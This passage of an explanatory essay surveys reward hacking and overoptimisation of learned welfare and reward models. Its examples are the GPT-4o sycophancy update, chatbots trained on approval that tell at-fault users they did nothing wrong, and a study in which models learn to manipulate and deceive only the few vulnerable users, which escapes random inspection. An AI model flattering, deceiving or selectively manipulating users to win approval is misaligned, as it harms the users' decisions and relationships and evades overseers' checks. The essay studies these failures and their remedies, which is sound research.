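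Before training, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. A hypothetical model that clears 78% of the blameless and 52% of the guilty has a d′ of 0.72 and a c of −0.41, so it separates the two groups about as well but clears everyone more readily. The real models changed in a similar way. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered c by between 0.46 and 0.69, depending on which language model did the judging, and did not lower d′.

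After training, the chatbot still responds differently to guilty and blameless people, but it more often tells the guilty that they did nothing wrong. Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want but doesn't care, is a much more extreme example of the gap between what a system can distinguish and what it has been trained to do.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers intended. The simulator correctly scored its validation-seeking users as pleased, given the personalities it had assigned them. Most of the effect remained even when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation, with no reference to agreement. A perfect detector of pleasure would not have closed the gap between being pleased and being better off.

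The usual tests for flattery and emotional intelligence did not detect the change. One of them counts any warm reply as validation, even if it also tells the person that they were wrong. Zhang and colleagues also examined models released by other groups. Five of the six they could use cleared more at-fault people who asked for honesty than the models they were built from. For one of the five, *Kardia-R1* (2025), the share cleared rose from 30% to 64%. Its developers had asked three psychology experts to compare its replies with those of other systems on qualities that included empathy and safety.

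The comparison of released models is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because those models differ from their starting points in several ways. Zhang and colleagues had also predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did. The controlled experiment used small models and simulated users. They tried penalising the chatbot for endorsing certain users, but the results varied so much between training runs that they offer no fix.

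### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached real users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

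ChatGPT's users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that a ChatGPT update used these marks as an additional reward. OpenAI says the marks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But the update's combined changes weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

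Some invented numbers show how an extra reward can do this. Suppose that the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs count for a share w of the total, then

honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest reply gets a higher total reward when w is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest reply by the same amount.

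OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers found the new model slightly "off". But nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and users in a trial had preferred the update, so the company launched it. The trial was a poor check because, like the extra reward, it depended on whether users liked the replies. The researchers in the story of the tanks made a similar mistake when they tested their network on photographs taken on the same days as the training photographs.

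Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are probably not the whole explanation. The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's first diagnosis was also broader, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Hibbard's precaution about balancing immediate gratification against long-term happiness was meant to prevent this fault.

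### Aiming at the users who reward harm

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious because so many people received it. Williams and Carroll had already shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on users' approval can produce behaviour that is much harder to notice. Carroll also worked on the mathematical model in which an AI system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and this study partly tests that idea on real language models. The researchers trained the models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation or deception, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive.

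The models also learned which users to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models identified them and behaved properly with everyone else. Training rewards this because manipulative replies lower approval from most users but raise it from a few, so a model that can tell these users apart gets the most approval by treating them differently.

This makes the behaviour difficult to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations contain manipulation, an inspector who reads 20 conversations at random has a 67% chance of seeing none of it (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Even with 100 conversations the chance is about 13%.

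Zhang and colleagues' chatbot, by contrast, became more lenient with everyone, apparently because it had no information about each user's goal and so had to treat them all in much the same way. When the researchers gave it each simulated user's goal during training, it told at least 96% of those who wanted validation that they were not in the wrong, whether or not they were, and became stricter with the others. This suggests that a system with more information about its users could harm them more selectively, giving the average user less to complain about.

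All the users in these two studies were simulated. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tested real people. Participants talked to either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict.

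The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may explain their effect. If a woman snaps at her sister and a chatbot tells her only that her anger is understandable, it gives her no reason to call her sister. The study measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than what they did. It is still the most direct evidence that a satisfaction rating can reward a chatbot for making things worse, and the effect was not limited to vulnerable people.

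### When asking people works better

Ratings can also improve on the alternatives. Social media companies have long ranked posts by engagement, which covers actions such as clicking and replying. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose with those users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking showed people more emotionally charged posts, and more that were hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. When asked, users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose to the others.

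Milli and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the ranking used people's stated preferences instead. People would see less anger, partisanship and hostility, but they might see more posts that agree with what they already think.

This favours asking people over watching them, a preference Hibbard's own argument about democracy should have led him to share. A user who replies furiously to an insult is highly engaged, but if asked, she can say that she would rather not have seen it. Asking has a drawback close to the fault in GPT-4o, though. People like to hear that they are right, and a system that gives them what they say they like will tend to tell them so.

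### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published in August, four months after the failed update, says that the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well". The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. On the same day, as 9to5Mac (2025) reported, ChatGPT began reminding people in long sessions to take a break.

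Time spent is a poor measure of benefit, so dropping it makes sense, but return visits are also a flawed measure. In the experiment on sycophantic advice, people were more likely to say they would return to the chatbot that left them less willing to make peace. A company that trained its model to bring people back could therefore reward sycophancy again. OpenAI says it pays attention to return visits, which doesn't necessarily mean it trains on them.

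OpenAI has also studied well-being more directly, working with researchers at the MIT Media Lab to examine how emotional conversations with ChatGPT affect people. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports that most users treated ChatGPT as a tool, but that heavy use was correlated with loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. We can't tell from this correlation which came first, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

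Platformer reports that OpenAI had 170 physicians and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to conversations about mental health. They found 39% to 52% fewer bad responses from a newer model than from GPT-4o. A clinician can recognise that a comforting reply is harmful even when the patient is grateful for it, which a thumbs-up would miss. But the experts disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether a response was desirable. Expert judgement of what is good for someone is also another measure that a model could learn to satisfy, and it is slow and expensive to collect.

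### How close these systems come to the thought experiments

In several of these cases, training failed in the way Hibbard's critics predicted. It rewarded a sign of happiness, and the system learned to produce that sign in ways that did people no good. The 2019 chatbots asked endless questions, and Zhang and colleagues' models told guilty people that they were innocent, even though the models could recognise who was guilty.

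Where these systems did harm, it was milder than Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagined, and none of them produced anything like a fixed smile hiding agony. People who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up probably did like what they had read. The systems mostly gave people real satisfaction that was bad for their relationships or decisions, as with the widower whose charming friend is emptying his account.

No one has reported that these systems deliberately behaved well while waiting for a better opportunity, either. The April update made GPT-4o flatter people openly, users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. Byrnes expects this ordinary process of finding and correcting a bad reward to keep working until a system can prevent the correction.

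The main thing the chatbots lacked was power over people's bodies and surroundings. The household robot turns to an implant only when the implant is likely enough to work. A chatbot has no chance of making one work because it has no hands or surgical tools, and its user can close the window or ask a friend for a second opinion. Evidence from chatbots therefore can't show what a system trained this way would do if it had such power, or how much of its present good behaviour depends on lacking it.

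A chatbot has some power over what people believe. Choosing what to show Bob was enough to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The participants who became less willing to make up with a friend or relative had only read text written by a chatbot, and they rated that chatbot more highly.

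## What happens when a learned welfare score is maximised

Smiles, laughter and ratings are reactions to a situation, but researchers have also trained networks to predict how good or pleasant the situation itself is for the people in it. A learned welfare model like this could replace the household robot's smile detector. The robot would describe several possible evenings to the model and bring about the one with the highest score. If a description mentioned the implant, the model could give that evening a low score even though the owner smiled throughout. But a search for high scores also tends to find situations that the model mistakenly scores too high.

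### How researchers train a welfare score

Most people can say whether they would prefer a picnic to a trip to the dentist, but few could give the picnic a precise score, so researchers train welfare models on comparisons. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected about 23,000 pairs of short written scenarios as part of ETHICS, a larger test of moral knowledge. Workers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person in the United States. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers discarded those that caused much disagreement. In one pair, a person bites into an apple that turns out to be sour in one scenario and into a capsule of laundry detergent in the other.

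The network gives each scenario a score U. When people prefer scenario s₁ to scenario s₂, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the apple scores 2 and the detergent 1, the predicted probability that people choose the apple is 73%, and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the penalty is 1.31. The penalty depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and the network isn't trained to identify which lives are worse than no life at all.

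The best network ranked 81.9% of the ordinary test pairs correctly, and 67.4% of a harder set that the researchers had filtered to remove superficial clues. Guessing would get 50%. Another network gave some absurd scores. It gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. It rated the death of everyone on Earth as better than a severe car accident. "My cup is half full" scored 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" scored −1.7, so a machine could have raised this measure of welfare by rewording its description of the cup. Language models have improved greatly since 2020, and a current one would probably rank the prizes correctly.

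Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, applied the same method to video. They worried that recommendation systems, by aiming at watch time, can keep people engaged but unhappy. They collected 61,046 silent clips, averaging about 14 seconds, and asked a dozen or so people per clip which of 27 emotions it evoked. For 26,670 of the clips, they also had people compare pairs by pleasantness. Nine people judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if at least eight agreed.

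The best network picked the more pleasant clip in 86.7% of pairs. It ordered whole lists of three or four clips correctly 44.6% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Knowledge of the world helped. Without earlier training on recognising human actions, the same network got only 63.4% of pairs right.

Mazeika and colleagues ran a check that is relevant to smiles. When they used reported joy alone to predict which of two clips was more pleasant, they were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Using all 27 emotions raised this to 89.6%. They had deliberately paired some clips that evoked similar emotions, which may explain part of the gap, but joy alone was still a very poor guide to how pleasant a clip was.

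The video score also concerns how the viewer feels rather than how the people on screen feel. Viewers may enjoy a clip of a man falling off a skateboard even if he did not enjoy the fall.

Reward models for chatbots use the same method. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to predict a score, which then serves as the reward for another system. People compare two replies to the same request, and the network learns to score the preferred one higher. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that their reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made by people who had supplied no training labels. Reward models have since grown, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used one with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 comparisons.

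Discarding disputed pairs makes the ETHICS and video labels cleaner, but it also removes the cases that would distinguish one idea of welfare from another. A hedonist and someone who thinks friendship is good in itself both prefer the sour apple to the detergent. They disagree about permanent bliss from an electrode, and more comparisons like the apple one won't settle that disagreement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the map.

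### Accuracy in a test and accuracy at the top

Suppose that a welfare model correctly judges 99.9% of randomly chosen evenings but gives the other 0.1% enormous scores that they do not deserve. If the robot compares n evenings and picks the one with the highest score, it will choose a misjudged evening whenever its list contains one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Evenings compared | Chance that the winner is a mistake |
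|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. A robot that can generate more plans gets worse results from it, because a longer list of plans is more likely to include one that the model scores wrongly.

Carlsmith describes a more general version of this argument. A slightly wrong measure of value may agree well with the true one among familiar possibilities, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where the two may stop agreeing. The highest-scoring possibility would then be no better, on average, than one chosen at random. He adds that this does not prove the measure has to be exactly right, because it still has to be shown when and why the two stop agreeing.

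Carlsmith also points out that people's values differ, so if every small difference ruined the outcome, a future optimised by one kind person would be worthless to another. He thinks many people would create futures far better than that by one another's standards. If he is right, some errors in a measure of welfare would not ruin the future, and it matters which kind of error a model makes.

### How much of a high score is real

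The size and shape of the errors can be put into a formula. Write the score of a situation as

U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is the model's error. Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a situation with score u then has an average true value of

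u × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, half of the score is real, so an evening that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter is real. The robot's evenings fall short of their scores, but a higher score still means a better evening, and searching harder still helps.

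This reassuring result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial gains and losses behave in this way. Suppose that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1, so that it exceeds 10 once in a hundred cases. Let the true value follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and compare this error with a bell-curve error of the same standard deviation as the true value:

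| Lowest score accepted | Average true value with bell-curve error | Average true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.02 |

In the last column, nearly every high score comes from a huge error. Raising the standard lowers the true value towards 0, the average for situations picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens whenever the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

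Companies often try to contain such errors with a penalty on KL divergence, the measure of drift from the starting model that Jaques and colleagues used for their cheerful chatbots. This penalty can fail when the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model's replies score above a million once in a trillion times, as the 1/x² rule implies, and training raises that frequency to once in 100,000 but changes nothing else. The average score rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. Users would notice no difference in 99,999 of 100,000 conversations and would be no better off.

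If the frequency of high scores fell exponentially instead, with a probability of e⁻ˣ of exceeding x, the same change would require a divergence of about 10, which the penalty could discourage. So Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. Most of the results looked like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. This suggests that the models' errors have light tails too, though a reward model that scores whole lives might behave differently from one that scores chats.

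Even light-tailed errors can stop maximisation from improving the true value if they depend on that value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exact for very good and very bad replies, but middling replies, with true values between −1 and 1, get a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Although the error averages zero at every level of quality, the highest scores nearly all go to middling replies with large positive errors, and the average true value of the top-scoring replies stops improving.

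### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. To study it experimentally, researchers need to know the true value of every reply, but asking people to rate each one would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and then optimised chatbots against the proxies. They could check the gold score at each stage.

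They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n replies and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. The gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far optimisation has gone. The constant α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's mistakes lower it later. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The reinforcement learning curve does not hold very close to d = 0.

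For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve gives:

| Replies compared | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | about 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. In both cases the decline is gradual, so an engineer who can measure the gold score has time to stop.

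Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 replies, and it held when they checked it on 60,000. Independent bell-curve errors can't explain why the gold score declined, because they would only make it fall short of the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping.

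Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, because replies that exploit the proxy may have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

Gao and colleagues note that their chatbots were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want. Both limits matter for Hibbard's machine. The judge was a fixed program, so no chatbot could change how it judged through flattery, fear or brain surgery, as a machine might with a human judge.

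### Larger models, more comparisons and other remedies

In the same experiments, larger proxies were more robust to optimisation, and β fell smoothly as their number of parameters grew. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely learned anything, and above that number more data helped. A larger chatbot did not exploit the proxy more. One with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although two sizes are too few to show a trend.

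Aouad and colleagues have worked out how much extra comparisons can help. In their model, the gain in true value cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is now the standard deviation of the true values of replies, K is the KL divergence the designers allow, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given request. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. With few comparisons, a longer search brings nothing more, and with a small allowance, more comparisons bring nothing more.

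If the gain grows as √(log M), doubling it requires raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula also gives a stopping point, though only to an order of magnitude. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, log(pM) is about 8, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 8,000 replies.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels were noise-free, and around 95% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Their judge was again a reward model, and they leave human judges to future work.

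Some methods train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these chatbots also get worse when training moves them too far from the original model, and that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits the results well. Correcting for the length of replies did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

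Another remedy is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. If each of five models overrated one reply in 1,000, and their mistakes were independent, all five would overrate the same reply once in 10¹⁵ replies. But models trained on the same data share mistakes. Five networks trained on the photographs of tanks would all have learned to detect clouds. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

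A pessimistic score subtracts points where the model has little data. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that a pessimistic method can succeed where the ordinary one fails, if the data cover the right cases. For a household robot, pessimism would lower the score of brain surgery, because people have labelled few examples of it, but it would also lower the score of any unfamiliar improvement.

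Penalties for drifting have a similar drawback. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. For the household robot, a penalty strong enough to prevent the implant surgery also prevents most of the useful learning. In the earlier example, an implant with a 90% chance of success brought 1,296,000 minutes of smiling, and good service brought 40,000. Suppose that the robot's starting behaviour includes the implant once in a billion times. Always choosing it then gives a divergence of ln(10⁹), or about 20.7. To cancel the gain, the penalty has to subtract about 60,600 minutes of smiling per unit of divergence. With that penalty, better cooking that doubled the owner's smiling from 40,000 minutes to 80,000 would become less than twice as likely as before.

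### The argument from generated faces

Some people think networks learn better than the concern about errors implies. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, argued this in 2022 using pictures of human faces. A face has many features, and leaving out the nose would ruin it. Nobody wrote down the rules for what a face looks like, but networks trained on photographs produce faces that most people take for real. If a network can learn everything important about faces, perhaps it can learn everything important about human values.

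Critics answered that these networks produce typical faces, whereas a maximiser would look for the most face-like image possible. Asking an image generator for its most probable face gives an ordinary person, but adjusting an image to maximise a classifier's "face" score has tended to give nightmarish patterns. Similarly, the ability to produce typical essays is not enough for somebody who wants an excellent one, because that requires a reliable judge of essays.

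Grace's defenders had a good reply, which is that a planner could work like an image generator. It would combine a model of what is typical with a score for what is good, and choose an option x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(λs(x))

where p(x) is how typical the option is, s(x) is its score, and λ sets how much the score counts. This is the same formula that describes a chatbot with an ideal KL penalty, so the dispute about faces is also a dispute about how hard to push.

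Suppose that a generator can produce an ordinary face, which scores 5, or a monstrosity, which scores 15 but is a million times less typical. When λ, the strength of the push toward high scores, is 0.5, the monstrosity appears about once in 7,000 images. It appears in 2% of images when λ is 1 and in 99.8% when λ is 2, although what the network has learned about faces is the same in every case.

The critics' remaining worry was that staying close to typical examples would rule out unusual goals. This does little harm when the goal is to produce a face, because faces are common in the training pictures. But a really good future might look strange to people today, and a planner that stayed close to the familiar would never propose it. This is more disappointing than alarming, since a familiar evening with good cooking is much better than an implant.

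Grace's example of face generators is strong evidence that networks can learn a complicated human concept without dropping an essential part. It counts against the idea that a recogniser would learn a crude category such as "anything shaped like a smile". It is much weaker evidence about which outputs would score highest on a learned measure, because nobody set the face generators to maximise a score.

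### Images that fool a classifier

More direct evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to make a network misjudge them. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers have since found such examples for many kinds of network.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation in 2014. For example, a network might multiply the brightness of each of 65,536 pixels by a weight and add the results, with half the weights equal to 0.01 and half to -0.01. If each pixel randomly gets lighter or darker by 1% of the brightness range, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.026. Lightening only the pixels with positive weights and darkening the others by the same amount moves the total by 6.6, because all the effects add up. Tests with random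 changes would make this network look very stable, although a deliberate search can move its score 256 times as far.

Zack Davis's essay "Ironing Out the Squiggles" (2024) connects these images with the debate about AI goals. It discusses adversarial training, in which engineers search for images that fool the network, label them correctly and train the network on them. Fooling the network then tends to take changes that people can see, so the network's boundaries are closer to theirs. But the engineers have to search at least as well as whatever will later attack the network. A household robot looking for high scores is such an attacker, even if it does not detect that it is exploiting a mistake.

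Kwa and colleagues tried an attack of this kind on a reward model, running 1,000 rounds of a search for high-scoring strings of text. The model resisted the attack fairly well. The best string was so unnatural that using it in 1% of replies would require a divergence of more than 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a stronger one might do better.

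Adversarial examples are the closest thing in real systems to Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces. A classifier can match people's labels on nearly every test photograph and still, with high confidence, give another image a label that no person would. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that agreement on ordinary examples does not determine which category the classifier has learned. Adversarial examples also support Hibbard's hope that more training can correct such mistakes, at least the ones that somebody finds.

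### What a better score leaves untouched

Most of these remedies aim at category errors, where the model gives a high score to something people would reject. Yudkowsky's other argument was about a machine that reads people's reactions correctly and produces them by altering the people. How a better model affects that problem depends on whose reactions it predicts.

Mazeika and colleagues changed the clips without altering the viewers, but a machine designed to maximise pleasantness could alter the viewer instead. Suppose it gives its owner a drug that makes a blank wall delightful. A perfect model of how the owner feels would correctly give an evening spent looking at the wall the highest score, so a more accurate model would not prevent this.

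The ETHICS model, by contrast, scores a written scenario as a typical American would have judged it in 2020, so drugging the owner does not change the model. If the scenario includes the robot drugging the owner without asking, the model can give the evening a low score. Hibbard's later design had the same advantage, because it evaluated the future by people's present values. However, a frozen model keeps its mistakes, and a strong search for high scores will find them.

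Engineers can correct a frozen model by collecting new labels as the machine enters new situations. Gao and colleagues estimate what this is worth. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by an extra

βd log k

With β at 0.2, d at 5 and k at 4, the benefit is about 1.4, more than the highest gain in the table of best-of-n results. The real benefit may be smaller, because this figure holds only if the constants stay the same at every stage and the distances can be added together.

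But fresh labels, like the agreement that trained Hibbard's two-layer design, give the machine a reason to influence the people who supply them. A designer could get labels from people the machine has never met. That works for a household robot, but much less well for Hibbard's machine, which was meant to talk with billions of people at once.

Even a good score from independent judges might stop being good under some kinds of optimisation. Skalse and colleagues (2022), whom Aouad and colleagues summarise, asked when a proxy is unhackable, meaning that increasing it never lowers the true reward. They found this condition very restrictive because, apart from trivial cases, the proxy has to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward.

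### Machines that do not search for the highest score

All of these failures occur only when a machine searches for the actions that maximise its welfare score. A machine could instead use a score without searching for its maximum, or have no score at all. For example, a robot that imitates good human carers would cook and tell jokes because they do. If its examples contain no implants, it would never implant anything, but it would also copy the carers' faults, such as lying politely about a bad haircut.

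Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise in 2016. The machine ranks plans by their score, as a maximiser does, but draws at random from the top fraction q of the plans that an imitator would produce. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely as it would be for the imitator. If the imitator would perform the surgery once in a billion decisions, a machine that draws from the top 1% would perform it at most once in ten million, however high the surgery scores. Over a million decisions, the chance that it ever performs the surgery is at most 10%.

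The great attraction of this guarantee is that it needs no assumption about the welfare model's errors. It does depend on the imitator being safe, and it limits the benefit as well as the harm. The robot can behave like a very good carer, but it can't discover a way of caring that no human carer would have tried. Making q smaller moves the robot back towards maximising the score. Kwa and colleagues' theorem covers a similar machine that picks at random among all plans scoring above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high threshold makes its choices no better than if it had ignored the scores.

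An AI can also be built to follow instructions instead of maximising a welfare score. A robot that cooks because its owner asked for dinner has no such score to raise, and if the owner tells it not to drug the soup, it obeys regardless of how drugging the soup would have scored. Today's chatbots partly work this way. They are first trained to imitate human text, then trained on comparisons between replies to produce the kind people prefer, usually with a limit on how far this second step can change them. When OpenAI changed the mix of rewards in that step, GPT-4o began to flatter users, although it still followed instructions and wrote much like a person.
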